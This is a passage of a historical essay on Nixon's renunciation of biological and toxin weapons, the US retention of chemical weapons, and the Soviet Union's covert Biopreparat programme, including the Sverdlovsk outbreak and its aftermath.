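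The participants in these discussions still thought the weapons were dangerous. In the same paper, the staff estimated that a small amount of agent could infect hundreds of square miles and warned that a clandestine attack could kill large segments of the American population. Vannoy called the weapons highly effective against civilians, and nobody in the minutes contradicted him. The staff based its conclusion that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility" on what the United States could do with them. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, they would add little to nuclear weapons. In a smaller war they would be illegitimate and slow, and as retaliation they would come too late.

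The field trials show that biological weapons work, but they do not refute the claim about the weapons' utility, because utility depends on what other weapons a state has. The staff's reasoning offers no reassurance about countries without nuclear weapons, which might find a cheap way to kill a city's population very useful.

The argument that biological weapons had little military use was weaker for incapacitating agents, even for the United States. The staff admitted that these might give a military advantage in a first strike against an unprepared enemy that could not escalate, meaning a poor country. They rejected this use because of its political consequences. Kissinger also doubted that the agents were as mild as their name implied. He told the Council that what the United States had was "lethal to anyone without two nurses". Low utility therefore does not fully explain the decision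 to renounce this class of weapon. Concern about how other governments would view a first strike with disease also played a part.

### The poor man's atomic bomb

A nuclear power that wants to keep others from acquiring a cheap means of mass killing also has reason not to advertise it. Continuing to improve its biological weapons shows other countries that it considers them worth having, and its research may show them how to develop their own. If it gives the weapons up and calls them useless, a poorer government might conclude that they are not worth the trouble.

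Meselson had reached something like this view in 1963, as a consultant to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. By his later account, he visited Fort Detrick, where an officer told him biological weapons were attractive because they cost much less than nuclear ones. He thought making mass killing cheap was about the last thing the United States should want.

In 2000, Tucker found a similar motive for Nixon's decision more plausible than the controversy over the sheep, which Regis had suggested. He describes the renunciation as an attempt to mislead other countries into thinking that biological weapons had little military value, when the secret trials had shown the opposite.

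At the October 1969 meeting, Kissinger asked whether countries could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones, and everyone agreed that they could. But in the paper on which Nixon based his decision, Kissinger did not mention discouraging poorer countries from acquiring biological weapons. He listed other arguments for limiting the programme to research: nuclear weapons already deterred a strategic biological attack, the effects of biological weapons were uncertain, using them first risked escalation and would look illegal, and research would protect the country from surprise. The paper was top secret, so if officials had wanted to mislead foreign governments, it would have been the natural place to say so.

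Officials were also not eager for the British treaty, although the strategic argument suggests they should have been. Kissinger recommended associating with the draft "in principle" only, some officials saw no urgency in it, and no agency wanted to accept it as it stood. They worried more about setting a precedent for other unverifiable arms control agreements. The strategic argument is a good reason for what Nixon did, and Kissinger surely understood it, but the review's papers give much stronger support to the simpler judgement that the weapons were not worth keeping.

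It is also hard to tell whether the American example discouraged other states. Tucker believes many more would have sought biological weapons if the United States had kept its own. He may be right, but by Cross and Carus's count the number of offensive programmes kept rising until the late 1970s, and the Soviet leadership did not believe the Americans had stopped.

### What Meselson's advocacy changed

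In 1966 Meselson helped organise a petition to President Johnson on chemical and biological weapons. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) reports over 5,000 signatures and describes the petition as a protest against developing biological weapons, but the petition's main request was to preserve the barriers against using both kinds of weapon. Meselson also wrote to journalists to get it press coverage. Johnson made no public reply and policy did not change.

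Three years later, Meselson was making much the same arguments but had better access to the White House. He and Kissinger had been colleagues at Harvard, and according to the Nixon Foundation, they ran into each other at an airport after Kissinger had joined the White House. The foundation exists to promote Nixon's reputation, and its account makes the president's staff look quick to consult critics. Meselson then gave Kissinger studies that, according to Wampler, described the high risks and limited usefulness of biological weapons. He also worked with the science advisers' panel that recommended renunciation that summer.

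On 30 April he testified in closed session to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He called biological weapons totally unpredictable and of no use to a country that already had the more reliable destructive power of nuclear weapons. The senators knew very little, and one asked what an aerosol was. When the committee released the transcript, with the secret parts removed, newspapers gave it prominent coverage.

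Laird wrote his memorandum to Kissinger on the same day, so the testimony cannot have prompted it. Laird was reacting to a year of bad news, and Congress would very likely have forced some review even without Meselson. He and the other scientists seem to have mattered more once the review was under way. A civilian official who wanted to overrule the Joint Chiefs needed an authoritative argument that overruling them was safe, and the science advisers supplied one in terms the Pentagon could use. The Office of Systems Analysis largely adopted their argument, Laird's office recommended the same course, and DuBridge repeated the argument in front of the president.

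Meselson's influence had limits. The petition also covered chemical weapons, and he argued for restraint on both with the same access and reputation. The administration agreed to submit the Geneva Protocol to the Senate, which was part of what he wanted on chemical weapons, but it kept the stockpile and went on using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. His advice prevailed on biological weapons, which the military did not much mind losing. Britain had ended its offensive work without a campaign, which suggests that such advocacy is not necessary. In the American case it probably made the decision quicker and more complete. Without the scientists, the second or third option, which kept some offensive work going, would have been an easy compromise with the Chiefs.

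### How historians weigh the causes

Neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs, as Wampler points out, so historians have had to infer their motives from the official papers. Tucker's 2000 review stressed the war in Vietnam and the message the decision sent to poorer countries. He suggested that giving up biological weapons let Nixon deflect criticism of the war and keep the option of modernising the chemical arsenal, which the Pentagon valued more. Tucker (2002), in *A Farewell to Germs*, gives much more weight to the television reports of early 1969 and to Meselson and the other scientific advisers.

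Tucker and Mahan (2009), in *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*, describe the U.S.-Soviet biological competition as no less dangerous than the nuclear arms race and say both sides had advanced capabilities by the late 1960s. If that is right, Nixon gave up a militarily important capability, and the generals' indifference is not enough to explain his decision. The small stocks that Wheeler and Vannoy described count somewhat against this view, though a country that can start production in thirty days doesn't need large stocks.

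David Goldman's *The Generals and the Germs* (2009) examines how Army leaders responded to the review. Their response is the best test of the claim that biological weapons had little military utility, because officers usually fight for weapons they expect to need. In October the Chiefs had asked for every capability under review. They alone favoured a chemical force big enough to respond in full to a large-scale gas attack, which Kissinger's staff thought would cost at least two to three billion dollars, and they opposed giving up even the old mustard gas until better agents were ready. Yet they gave up the biological programme, which cost $7 million a year, in one meeting. That is good evidence that they valued it far less than gas. It does not show that they thought it worthless, since Wheeler had just told the president that being unable to respond would be a catastrophe.

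## Toxins given up, chemical weapons kept

When Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, he said nothing about toxins and kept the right to hold chemical weapons for retaliation. Over the next three months, his officials had to decide which policy covered toxins. Nixon gave up toxins too, while the Army kept its nerve gas and mustard gas for another two decades. The two decisions are useful to compare because the president, his advisers and the public mood were the same, but the weapons' value to the armed services was very different.

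### Where toxins belonged

American military writers had until recently classed toxins as biological agents. The UN report that Thant published in 1969 classed them as chemicals, and Nixon's review had not settled the matter. Admiral Vannoy later conceded that the services had given toxins "very slight attention" while working on biological weapons.

After the announcement the definition mattered a good deal. If toxins counted as chemicals, the Army could make them for use in retaliation. But it only knew how to produce them in quantity from living organisms, so the United States would be running a biological production line soon after promising to stop. By the end of the year the *New York Times* had reported that the agencies disagreed about the classification, according to a Pentagon paper in the U.S. State Department's list of documents. (Tucker and Mahan's study dates one event of that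 December to 1970, which is a slip.)

Laird wanted toxins classed as chemical weapons. In a memorandum to the other agencies about terminology on 9 December, he wrote that it was virtually impossible to imagine planning for chemical and biological warfare together. He added that the United States had no biological warfare capability, although the Army had not yet destroyed its stocks. He later told a House committee that toxins properly belonged to chemical warfare.

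The toxin stocks were minor. According to Wampler's summary of a December memorandum by Michael Guhin of Kissinger's staff, they consisted of 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin, a few hundred pounds of an incapacitating toxin and tiny research samples of others. A January paper gave lower figures for the bulk stocks, called them a token capability, and noted that the bullets were obsolete and due for destruction. Guhin thought the government should classify toxins as chemicals, then decide their future based on their usefulness as chemical weapons. On 31 December 1969, Kissinger ordered a broader review in *National Security Study Memorandum 85* that included the effect on America's international position.

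### What the services saw in them

Kissinger chaired the main discussion on 29 January 1970. The minutes, which Mauroni reprints, begin with the officials struggling to define a toxin. McRae defined disease as the introduction of foreign matter into the body, and Kissinger asked whether nerve gas and mustard gas were foreign matter too. Mauroni finds it amazing that nobody in the room could give a better definition.

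The main military argument for toxins was that a small amount might cover as large an area as a much bigger load of nerve gas, so there would be less to ship to a war. Toxins also offered the best prospect of a weapon that would make soldiers ill without killing them, which, according to Guhin, was the only kind the Joint Chiefs thought worth developing. Vannoy, again speaking for the Chiefs, said that the services knew too little about toxins to rule them out, and that toxins might turn out to be "the best thing we have".

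Kissinger asked what toxins would be for. The United States had promised not to use chemical weapons first, so it could use toxins only to retaliate. An enemy that had started a toxin attack would already be wearing masks, which protect well against toxins. McRae agreed that a commander who had the choice would reply with agents that also attack the skin. Vannoy replied that a leaky mask would be more dangerous against toxins, because they work at smaller doses. Kissinger said he was not convinced that toxins were militarily useful, and pointed out that the services had always put their effort into other chemical weapons.

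### The three options

An interdepartmental group had reduced the choice to three:

- keep the right to develop, stockpile and retaliate with any toxin, however the Army made it;
- give up toxins made from living organisms, but keep that right for toxins made by chemical synthesis;
- give up all toxin weapons and do research only for defence.

The Joint Chiefs wanted the full option, but hardly anyone else did, because it would undermine the November announcement. McRae warned that the country would be "getting into biological production by the back door", and Kissinger expected critics to call the renunciation a "grandstand play".

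David Packard, Laird's deputy, and Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, supported the synthetic-only option. DuBridge (1970), in *Revised Paper, dated 4 February 1970, on Toxins (NSSM–85)*, argued that it would satisfy most critics, because the Pentagon would not need the biological plant at Pine Bluff, and would still let the services develop toxins "as ordinary chemicals". But the distinction depended entirely on how the toxin was made. The substance would be identical either way, so a country could make it biologically and claim otherwise.

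The State Department and the arms control agency wanted to give up all toxins. Gerard Smith (1970), in *U.S. Policy on Toxins*, told Kissinger that the case for retaliating with toxins was not persuasive and that the political costs were "incommensurately high". He argued that keeping the option would damage the credibility of the November announcement, make it harder to win support for the British draft treaty, and complicate the Senate's consideration of the Geneva Protocol. It might also interest other countries in toxins.

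Frank Shakespeare, who ran the US Information Agency, the government's publicity service abroad, also wanted the complete ban, because he thought the public at home and abroad would accept it most readily. He told the January meeting that keeping toxins would weaken the whole effect of the president's statement, and he worried that even the synthetic-only option would cause vast public relations problems. Richard Pedersen of the State Department told the same meeting that toxins might be chemical, but "they are biological in the public mind".

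### Nixon's choice

Kissinger recommended the synthetic-only option in a memorandum to Nixon in February. He argued that the field was new and that the country should not give up a weapon before it knew the weapon's potential. He also argued that if the United States gave up a weapon it could make chemically, people would ask why it did not give up all chemical weapons, and the whole retaliatory gas programme might come under attack.

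Nixon initialled the papers, but above his initials someone wrote "Option III", the complete ban. The State Department's editors could not identify the handwriting. According to one later account, Kissinger changed his mind, which would explain the note, though his written advice had favoured a different option. On 14 February 1970 the White House announced that the United States would give up toxin weapons however they were made, and a secret order six days later limited toxin work to defensive research. The Army's biological plant at Pine Bluff was transferred to the health department in 1971 and became a toxicology centre.

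The interviewer's introduction to Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview with Meselson, credits him with persuading Nixon to end the toxin research. On 20 January, Meselson sent Kissinger *What Policy for Toxins?* (Meselson, 1970), which makes the fullest case for the ban in any of the documents. He answered the weight argument by comparing quantities. A large chemical campaign in Europe would take some tens of tons of nerve gas munitions a day, and toxins could reduce that, but American forces were already firing thousands of tons of ordinary munitions a day in Vietnam. He argued that the saving was too small to matter to a rich country but would matter much more to a poor one, which gave the United States a reason not to pioneer the technology.

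He also thought a government without nuclear weapons might be put off by the "odium and uncertainties" of germ weapons but still be tempted by a toxin that could kill a population. He warned that a toxin programme would lose Nixon the credit he had just earned, quoting a *Washington Post* editorial of 9 January: "He can scarcely have renounced typhoid only to embrace botulism."

Smith's memorandum makes several of the same points, and Meselson had sent his paper to other officials, so he may well have supplied some of Smith's arguments. But Kissinger had the paper for about three weeks and still recommended the synthetic-only option. Meselson could deserve the credit if he changed Kissinger's mind at the last moment, but no memorandum from those days shows that he did. The State Department, the arms control agency and the Information Agency all favored the complete ban by then, so crediting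 "one man" is too generous.

Low military value explains why Nixon could give up toxins with little military loss, but not why he went beyond Kissinger's advice. Nobody had yet synthesised a toxin of military interest, the paper estimated that doing so would take at least three to five years, and Vannoy said there would be no crash programme because toxins were not a high enough priority. Both the synthetic-only option and the complete ban would have left the Army without toxin weapons for years. They differed in how they would look and in what they would do for the British treaty and the Protocol. Here public feeling probably did tip the decision, helped by the diplomacy. It worked through officials who worried about embarrassment, few of whom expressed any horror of their own.

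### Why the Army kept its gas

The scandals of 1968 and 1969 had all involved chemical weapons, yet Nixon gave up only the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemicals and kept the stockpile. The government's *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970) gives a tentative figure of about 33,000 tons of agent, with no new production.

Meselson's toxin paper clearly explains what the gas was for, although he thought the argument deserved more scrutiny. Troops who expect gas have to wear masks and heavy suits, which slow them down and tire them. If only one side has gas, only the other side has to wear this gear. A stock of nerve gas lets a defender impose the same burden on an attacker, which removes much of the attacker's reason to use gas first. Germs act too slowly for this purpose, and toxins could serve it only poorly because a mask is enough protection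 against them.

Giving up biological weapons was partly a way to protect the chemical arsenal. Laird's December memorandum on terminology continued his effort to separate the two kinds of weapon. He used similar tactics in 1972, when he proposed a treaty that would ban producing and transferring lethal chemicals but let countries keep their existing stocks. He told the Secretary of State that this would satisfy legitimate demands while "deflecting pressures for broader, harmful proposals". The Joint Chiefs would not go so far. They wanted to replace the ageing stock with binary weapons, which keep two less dangerous ingredients apart until firing, and they said that nobody could verify a ban.

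Public feeling restricted chemical weapons in these years. Laird admitted that attitudes in the country, along with tight budgets, made any large expansion unrealistic. Early in 1973 the Joint Staff estimated that only about 14 per cent of the stockpile would be in munitions ready for use in the 1980s. The officers had reason to favour a low figure, since it supported their case for new weapons, but much of the rest was old mustard gas in bulk or filled shells and rockets for systems going out of service.

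The State Department then tried to end chemical weapons production altogether. *A Proposed Initiative on Chemical Weapons Limitations (NSSM 157)*, by Deputy Secretary of State Rush, proposed that the United States unilaterally renounce production, including that of binary weapons. Rush's later memorandum, *NSSM 157 (Review of United States Position on Chemical Weapons Prohibition)*, called the case for binaries questionable and identified them as the main issue dividing the agencies. The Pentagon objected that a president without gas might have to answer a Soviet gas attack with nuclear weapons or do nothing. It won the argument inside the government, but Congress refused to fund a binary plant while Gerald Ford was president.

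Even the Army's commitment to chemical weapons wavered. It decided to abolish its Chemical Corps and reversed the decision only in 1976, after the 1973 Arab-Israeli war revealed how heavily the Soviet Union and its allies had invested in protecting their troops from chemical attack. The services wanted chemical weapons much more than biological ones, but did not always put them first.

### From binary weapons to the 1993 treaty

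Ronald Reagan eventually persuaded Congress to restart production, and the United States made binary weapons from 1987 to 1990. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Deterring Chemical War* presented the new weapons as a modest upgrade that would deter the Soviet Union and prepare the ground for a verifiable ban. A ban did follow. In June 1990 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to stop production and destroy most of their stocks. On 13 May 1991 Bush announced that the United States would give up chemical weapons altogether. Spring (1991), in *Four Principles for Curtailing The Proliferation of Biological and Chemical Arms*, links this decision partly to the fear during the Gulf War that Iraq would use gas or germs on American troops. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons and provides for inspections, opened for signature in January 1993. The United States destroyed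 the last of its declared stock in 2023.

By 1993 the main military objections to a ban had weakened. The Soviet Union no longer existed, and inspectors would be able to visit factories and storage sites. In 1972 the Chiefs had thought such inspections could never provide effective verification. American forces had just beaten an enemy armed with gas without using any themselves. A country with the strongest conventional forces gains when nobody has gas, much as a nuclear power gains when nobody has biological weapons. Iraq's gas attacks on Iranians and Kurds in the 1980s had also renewed revulsion at chemical weapons, so it is hard to say how much of the change had military causes. But in 1969 public disgust and hostility in Congress had not been enough to remove a weapon that the services wanted.

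Two decisions by one government can support only a limited conclusion, partly because they were not independent. Nixon had publicly renounced germ weapons three months before he decided about toxins, and he wanted to protect that announcement. Without it, he might have kept toxins. Toxins also had few defenders in the armed services and almost no stockpile, so the decision to give them up does not show whether public feeling could have overcome even a moderate military interest.

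The comparison also assumes that people reviled gas and toxins about equally, but Bentley argues that the taboos on chemical and biological weapons may differ. Some evidence from the time supports her. Pedersen thought the public would see toxins as biological whatever the scientists said, and the *Post* editorial attributed the revulsion against biological warfare to the belief that disease should not be a weapon of war. If most Americans felt that way, toxins may have carried a stigma that nerve gas did not, and revulsion could explain more of the difference between the two decisions than the military arguments suggest.

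## The Soviet Union signs the ban and expands its programme

The Soviet Union opposed a separate treaty on biological weapons until 1971. Soviet and American diplomats then settled the final text between them, dropping a ban on research that Britain had proposed. The Soviet Union signed the Convention on 10 April 1972 and became one of its three depositaries, with Britain and the United States, which keep the treaty's official copies and receive other governments' ratifications. When it ratified the Convention in 1975, it declared that it possessed no biological weapons.

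The Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme since 1928, and it was greatly expanding the programme when it signed the ban. Leitenberg's written testimony for the US House of Representatives, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), dates the Communist Party's decision to expand it to the end of 1971, a few months before the signing. Milton Leitenberg, an arms control scholar at the University of Maryland, wrote the standard history of the programme with the microbiologist Raymond Zilinskas. They interviewed former officials and scientists, and in 2006 they obtained Central Committee papers covering 1986 to 1992. The evidence for the programme's last years is therefore much better than the evidence for the decision to expand it, which historians know mainly from later accounts.

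### Biopreparat

Until the early 1970s the programme belonged mostly to the Ministry of Defence, whose scientists selected and bred natural strains. The expanded programme was supposed to use molecular genetics, partly to get round an enemy's vaccines and medicines. That required civilian biologists, and the government needed to hide them. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. David Kelly, a Porton Down microbiologist who later inspected several of its institutes, calls it a cover for offensive research, development and production in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002).

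Biopreparat gave each institute two cover stories, according to Leitenberg's 2013 slides for CISSM, his research centre at Maryland. The first, for local people, was that the institute did civilian work, and about 15 per cent of its work was civilian to make this believable. The second, for employees with some access, was that they were developing defences. Only those with the highest clearance officially knew that the work was offensive. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 employees had that clearance. Igor Domaradsky, who headed Biopreparat's research council, thought anyone who hadn't worked it out must be very naive.

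Scientists in the military institutes knew about the Convention, but their superiors told them the Americans were cheating. Many Biopreparat scientists later said nobody had told them about the treaty. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported in 1975 that the treaty had come into force but did not print the two articles that contain its main obligations.

Estimates of the programme's size vary. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, spread across Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, health and agriculture, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Tucker, in *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military facilities and nearly fifty institutes and plants under civilian cover. Cross and Carus say only that the programme had tens of thousands of staff. The highest figure, 65,000, comes from a review of Leitenberg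 and Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quoted on the website of the bookseller Abbey's. The reviewer applies it to the whole period from 1928 to 1992, so it may not describe any single year. All such totals also include people like the 4,170 Vector employees without top clearance, and it is hard to say how many of them knew they were making weapons.

The programme held at least seven or eight plants in reserve, ready to produce thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order from Moscow. By comparison, General Wheeler had given the size of the American stocks in 1969 in pounds.

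### What the weapons were for

Nobody outside the Russian government knows how the Soviet military planned to use its biological weapons, and some of the people who built them may not have known either. Cross and Carus note that there is so little evidence of a doctrine that the armed forces may never have had one for battlefield use.

Leitenberg tries to infer the targets from the means of delivery. The bombers that would have carried the weapons could not reach the continental United States except Alaska. He found no evidence that a missile warhead was finished, although others have reported one. Work on a warhead began in the 1970s and stalled. That leaves Europe, the NATO bases around it, and China as possible targets. He can't tell whether the planners meant to attack soldiers or civilians. In his slides, he raises the possibility that the programme was weapons buying "run amok", in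 which officials built a huge research effort and huge factories without anyone deciding what the weapons were for.

Leitenberg thinks retaliation can't have been the purpose of the Soviet programme after 1971, since the Americans had ended theirs. But this holds only if Soviet leaders believed the American programme had ended.

### Did Moscow think the renunciation was a hoax?

The United States had given Moscow some reason to doubt its renunciation of biological weapons. From the mid-1960s the FBI and the US Army used double agents to pass false information about American chemical and biological work, hoping to mislead Soviet weapons scientists. After November 1969 this included a claim that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year, a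 few months before the Soviet decision to expand.

Leitenberg seems to have changed his judgement of the operation. In their 2012 history, he and Zilinskas wrote that the false belief "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax, a passage quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later he told Congress that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the Convention. The Central Committee papers do not mention it, and none of his informants had heard of it. Its absence from the papers is weak evidence, because they begin fifteen years after the decision, but the interviews are stronger evidence. Both statements could be true if the deception increased anthrax production in a programme that Moscow would have expanded anyway.

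The Soviet government also doesn't seem to have been eager to learn whether the American programme existed. Washington invited Soviet ministers to see the converted American sites at Fort Detrick and Pine Bluff, and they treated the offer with disdain. Soviet intelligence never identified a place where the supposed programme could have been operating. The claim that the US had one was still useful to tell scientists, and the KGB, the Soviet security service, made it in briefings without offering any evidence.

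Leitenberg also suggests the opposite motive, that some leaders believed the Americans really had stopped and saw a chance to get ahead. He cites Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected and whose account suggests cynical deception by the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and the military. Different people in the same government could easily have held these opposing beliefs.

### Ovchinnikov and the weapons bureaucracy

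In 1971 the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov and three other senior scientists sent the Central Committee a memorandum arguing that molecular genetics could produce advances in biological weapons that older breeding methods had not. Leitenberg thinks they mainly wanted money, because they were competing for resources to do molecular genetics and a military purpose was a good way to get them. Soviet genetics had only recently recovered from decades of suppression by Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist with Stalin's support.

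Like Meselson in Washington, Ovchinnikov had a scientific reputation and access to senior officials, but he used them to argue for biological weapons. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a large programme driven by powerful new biotechnologies. Those technologies barely existed in 1971, however. Biologists first spliced genes from different organisms in 1972 and 1973, so the Soviet scientists were arguing from what biotechnology might later make possible.

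The Ministry of Defence was unenthusiastic about the new programme and in part carried on with its old methods. It stockpiled only agents of the older kind, and the genetically modified ones were not ready until around 1990. Leitenberg suspects that the scientists had help from the Military-Industrial Commission, which supervised all Soviet weapons development, but he infers this from the Commission's position and has no document that shows it. He thinks a few officials in the Commission, one directorate of the General Staff and the Central Committee's staff then set the policy between them. The Soviet Union had no legislature that could ask what the money was for, as McCarthy and McIntyre did in the United States in 1969.

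The Convention provided for no inspections, so the risk of getting caught was low. Leitenberg counts eighteen years of successful cheating. The low risk explains why the leadership thought it could cheat, but not why it wanted to. The best-documented influences are lobbying by scientists and the habits of the weapons bureaucracy. The evidence for what Brezhnev and his colleagues believed is poor.

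### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city of 1.2 million people, 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. The city had a military microbiology facility known as Compound 19. Anthrax is mainly a disease of livestock, and people can catch it through the skin, by eating infected meat or by breathing it in. How the victims were infected mattered because infected meat would mean a public health failure, while inhaled anthrax would point to the military.

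The Western press reported the outbreak in early 1980. Articles in Soviet medical and legal journals attributed it to an outbreak among animals south of the city, which had spread to people through contaminated meat and contact with sick animals. American intelligence agencies believed that spores had escaped from Compound 19. The Carter and Reagan administrations raised the matter with Moscow six or seven times, and the foreign ministry responded by accusing the Americans of harming the Convention and destroying détente. Other governments did little, and Kelly notes that there was no concerted international response.

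Western scientists disagreed about the cause of the outbreak for more than a decade. Meselson had been asking to send independent investigators, and in 1986 he was able to speak in Moscow with doctors who had treated the victims. Two of those doctors came to the United States in 1988 and described 96 cases, 79 in the gut and 17 in the skin, with no lung infections. Meselson and several colleagues found their account plausible, though they wanted more evidence from autopsies and on how the disease had spread. They were wrong, but the account had some basis, since anthrax had been present in the region's animals since before the revolution, and sheep and cattle had died that spring.

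Boris Yeltsin, who had been the party chief of the Sverdlovsk region during the 1979 anthrax outbreak there, ordered an inquiry into its cause after he became president of Russia. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted "that our military developments were the cause". He gave no details. The chairman of the committee Yeltsin had created to oversee chemical and biological disarmament then publicly doubted this explanation.

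Meselson's team reached the city the following month and returned in August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers rebuilt the list of patients from other sources. They had a government list of 68 dead, drawn up to compensate the families, along with pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, some hospital lists, and names and dates on gravestones. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin directed interviews with the relatives and friends of 43 of the dead and with survivors or their families, asking mainly where each patient had lived and worked. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, *Science*, 1994) identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died.

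They knew where 66 of these patients lived and worked, and mapped where each had probably been in the daytime in the first week of April. Sixty fell inside a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Cases caused by bad meat would not form such a strip. Five of the others were men who lived and worked elsewhere but had attended reserve training at an army base inside the strip. Their classes had begun on Monday 2 April, which helped to fix the date of exposure.

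The researchers compared the strip with weather records from the city's airport. The wind blew along it for most of 2 April, but not again before people started to fall ill, and only rarely during the rest of the month. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages on the same line, up to 50 kilometres from the compound. The first people and animals fell ill two to three days after 2 April. Russian pathologists had published autopsy evidence that the victims had inhaled anthrax. Together these findings make the meat story very unlikely.

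The study could not show that the Soviet Union had broken the Convention. Officials at Compound 19 said they had been working on a vaccine, which the Convention allows, and the researchers did not learn what had caused the release. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, told Frontline, an American television programme, that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. He didn't work at the compound, so his account is second-hand.

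The Sverdlovsk accident shows how hard it can be to detect cheating. It happened in a large city, killed dozens of people and reached the newspapers within a year, and American intelligence had the right explanation early on. It still took fifteen years and the collapse of the Soviet state to convince outside scientists of the source. Most cheating does not cause an epidemic, so it is likely to be harder to detect.

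### Pasechnik, Alibek and Gorbachev's denials

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989, and British and American officials questioned him for months. According to Kelly, the two governments already had an impressive collection of intelligence on Soviet violations, but only Pasechnik's account was credible enough to get the attention of President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher.

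The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, had been discussing the programme since November 1986 under the name "Special Problems". Talks on a chemical weapons ban had raised the prospect of foreign inspectors at Soviet sites. The leadership planned to destroy the stockpiles and keep the rest of the programme. But the military and Biopreparat obtained one extension after another, and destruction apparently began only in late 1989.

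Britain and the United States protested formally in the spring of 1990 and offered to settle the matter quietly. (Leitenberg dates the protest to March in his testimony and to May in his slides.) Soviet officials drafted a denial. Alibekov, who later changed his name to Ken Alibek, took it to the deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, who told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true." Alibek later agreed that the denial was a lie from beginning to end.

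Bush, Thatcher and their officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister on as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991. The Politburo papers show that Gorbachev knew about the programme and denied it. His denial is odd because he had agreed to scrap whole classes of missiles and tens of thousands of tanks, which the Soviet military valued far more than the programme. Leitenberg's explanation is that military officials lied to him about the details and that he was losing his grip on power. Eastern Europe had left the Soviet bloc, the Baltic republics wanted independence and Moscow was short of food. London and Washington did not want to weaken him further. Leitenberg seems not fully satisfied with this explanation, but he offers no better one.

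Gorbachev allowed visits, and in January 1991 a British and American team went to four Biopreparat institutes that Pasechnik had known well. Their hosts had had months to clean up and kept the visitors out of some laboratories by claiming a quarantine. At one institute, technical staff admitted to research on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. A Soviet team visited four American sites that December and found derelict equipment from before 1969, which it described as a mothballed capability. Alibek, who was part of the Soviet side, defected to the United States in the autumn of 1992 and confirmed that his colleagues had deceived the British and American visitors.

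### The 1992 agreement and its collapse

Yeltsin took power at the end of 1991. Under American pressure he publicly admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme, and on 11 April 1992 he ordered it to end. He promised to dismiss the officers in charge, who had advised him in January to continue it, but he never did.

That summer another defector reported that the work was still going on. Britain and the United States demanded talks, and on 14 September 1992 the three governments issued a joint statement known as the Trilateral Agreement. Russia said that it had stopped offensive research and agreed to let the others visit any non-military biological site at any time, as long as they respected commercial secrets. The statement also provided for talks on visits to military sites, exchanges of information about past programmes, and help with converting factories to civilian use.

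British and American teams visited four Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994. (A British minister told Parliament there had been five (Hansard, 1994), probably counting a Russian inquiry at Pasechnik's old institute that Western officials observed in November 1992.) At three of the four, the teams found signs of activity since 1975 that made little sense for civilian work, such as large production lines in hardened buildings. Kelly, who took part in every visit, thought the teams had confirmed the intelligence without finding a "smoking gun".

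The process broke down over military sites and reciprocity. Russia insisted on visiting Western sites in return, and in early 1994 its teams went to three American sites and one British one. Two of the sites belonged to the drug company Pfizer, which agreed only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Russian negotiators then demanded agreement on detailed "rules of the road" before anyone entered a military laboratory. Their terms would have limited visits to two days and allowed the host to define a site so narrowly that neighbouring buildings were off limits. They also wanted access to American military medical laboratories overseas. The British and Americans gave a confidential account of their former programmes in April 1994, but the Russian account that October fell well short of what they had expected.

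Leitenberg blames the failure of the talks on the Russian negotiators and an indifferent Yeltsin. Kelly also criticises Russia, but he thinks all three governments lost the will to continue. In his account, the last step was a letter from the Russian foreign minister to the American Secretary of State in April 1996, which received no reply.

The agreement had some success. Russia dismantled some equipment, and several Biopreparat sites turned to civilian work, though Kelly suspects that they did so as much for the money as because of the agreement. American and European aid programmes later opened the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites to foreigners, who found legitimate work under way there. The three main Ministry of Defence laboratories, including the one in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), stayed closed to foreigners.

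### Present allegations against Russia

The American government believes that the programme never ended. In its annual compliance report, the State Department (2025) found that Russia maintains an offensive programme in violation of the Convention, having "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet one. It judged that the programme could produce and deploy agents for a range of military purposes. The department cited continuing renovation of the Defence Ministry's virology institute at Sergiyev Posad, declarations that omit the military sites, and a Russian law that criminalises disclosing information about the Soviet programme. The United States imposed sanctions on three Russian government bodies and four companies in May 2024.

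The department's published evidence is circumstantial. A country that still had an offensive programme would renovate its old laboratories and keep quiet about them, but so might a secretive country doing defensive research. The department may have better evidence that it can't release. Its record is mixed. The first of these reports, in 1984, which New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* quotes, accused Moscow of keeping an offensive programme and of producing, transferring and using toxins. The accusation about the programme was right. Leitenberg's research on the Soviet archives and officials found no production of the "yellow rain" fungal toxins at the centre of the other charge.

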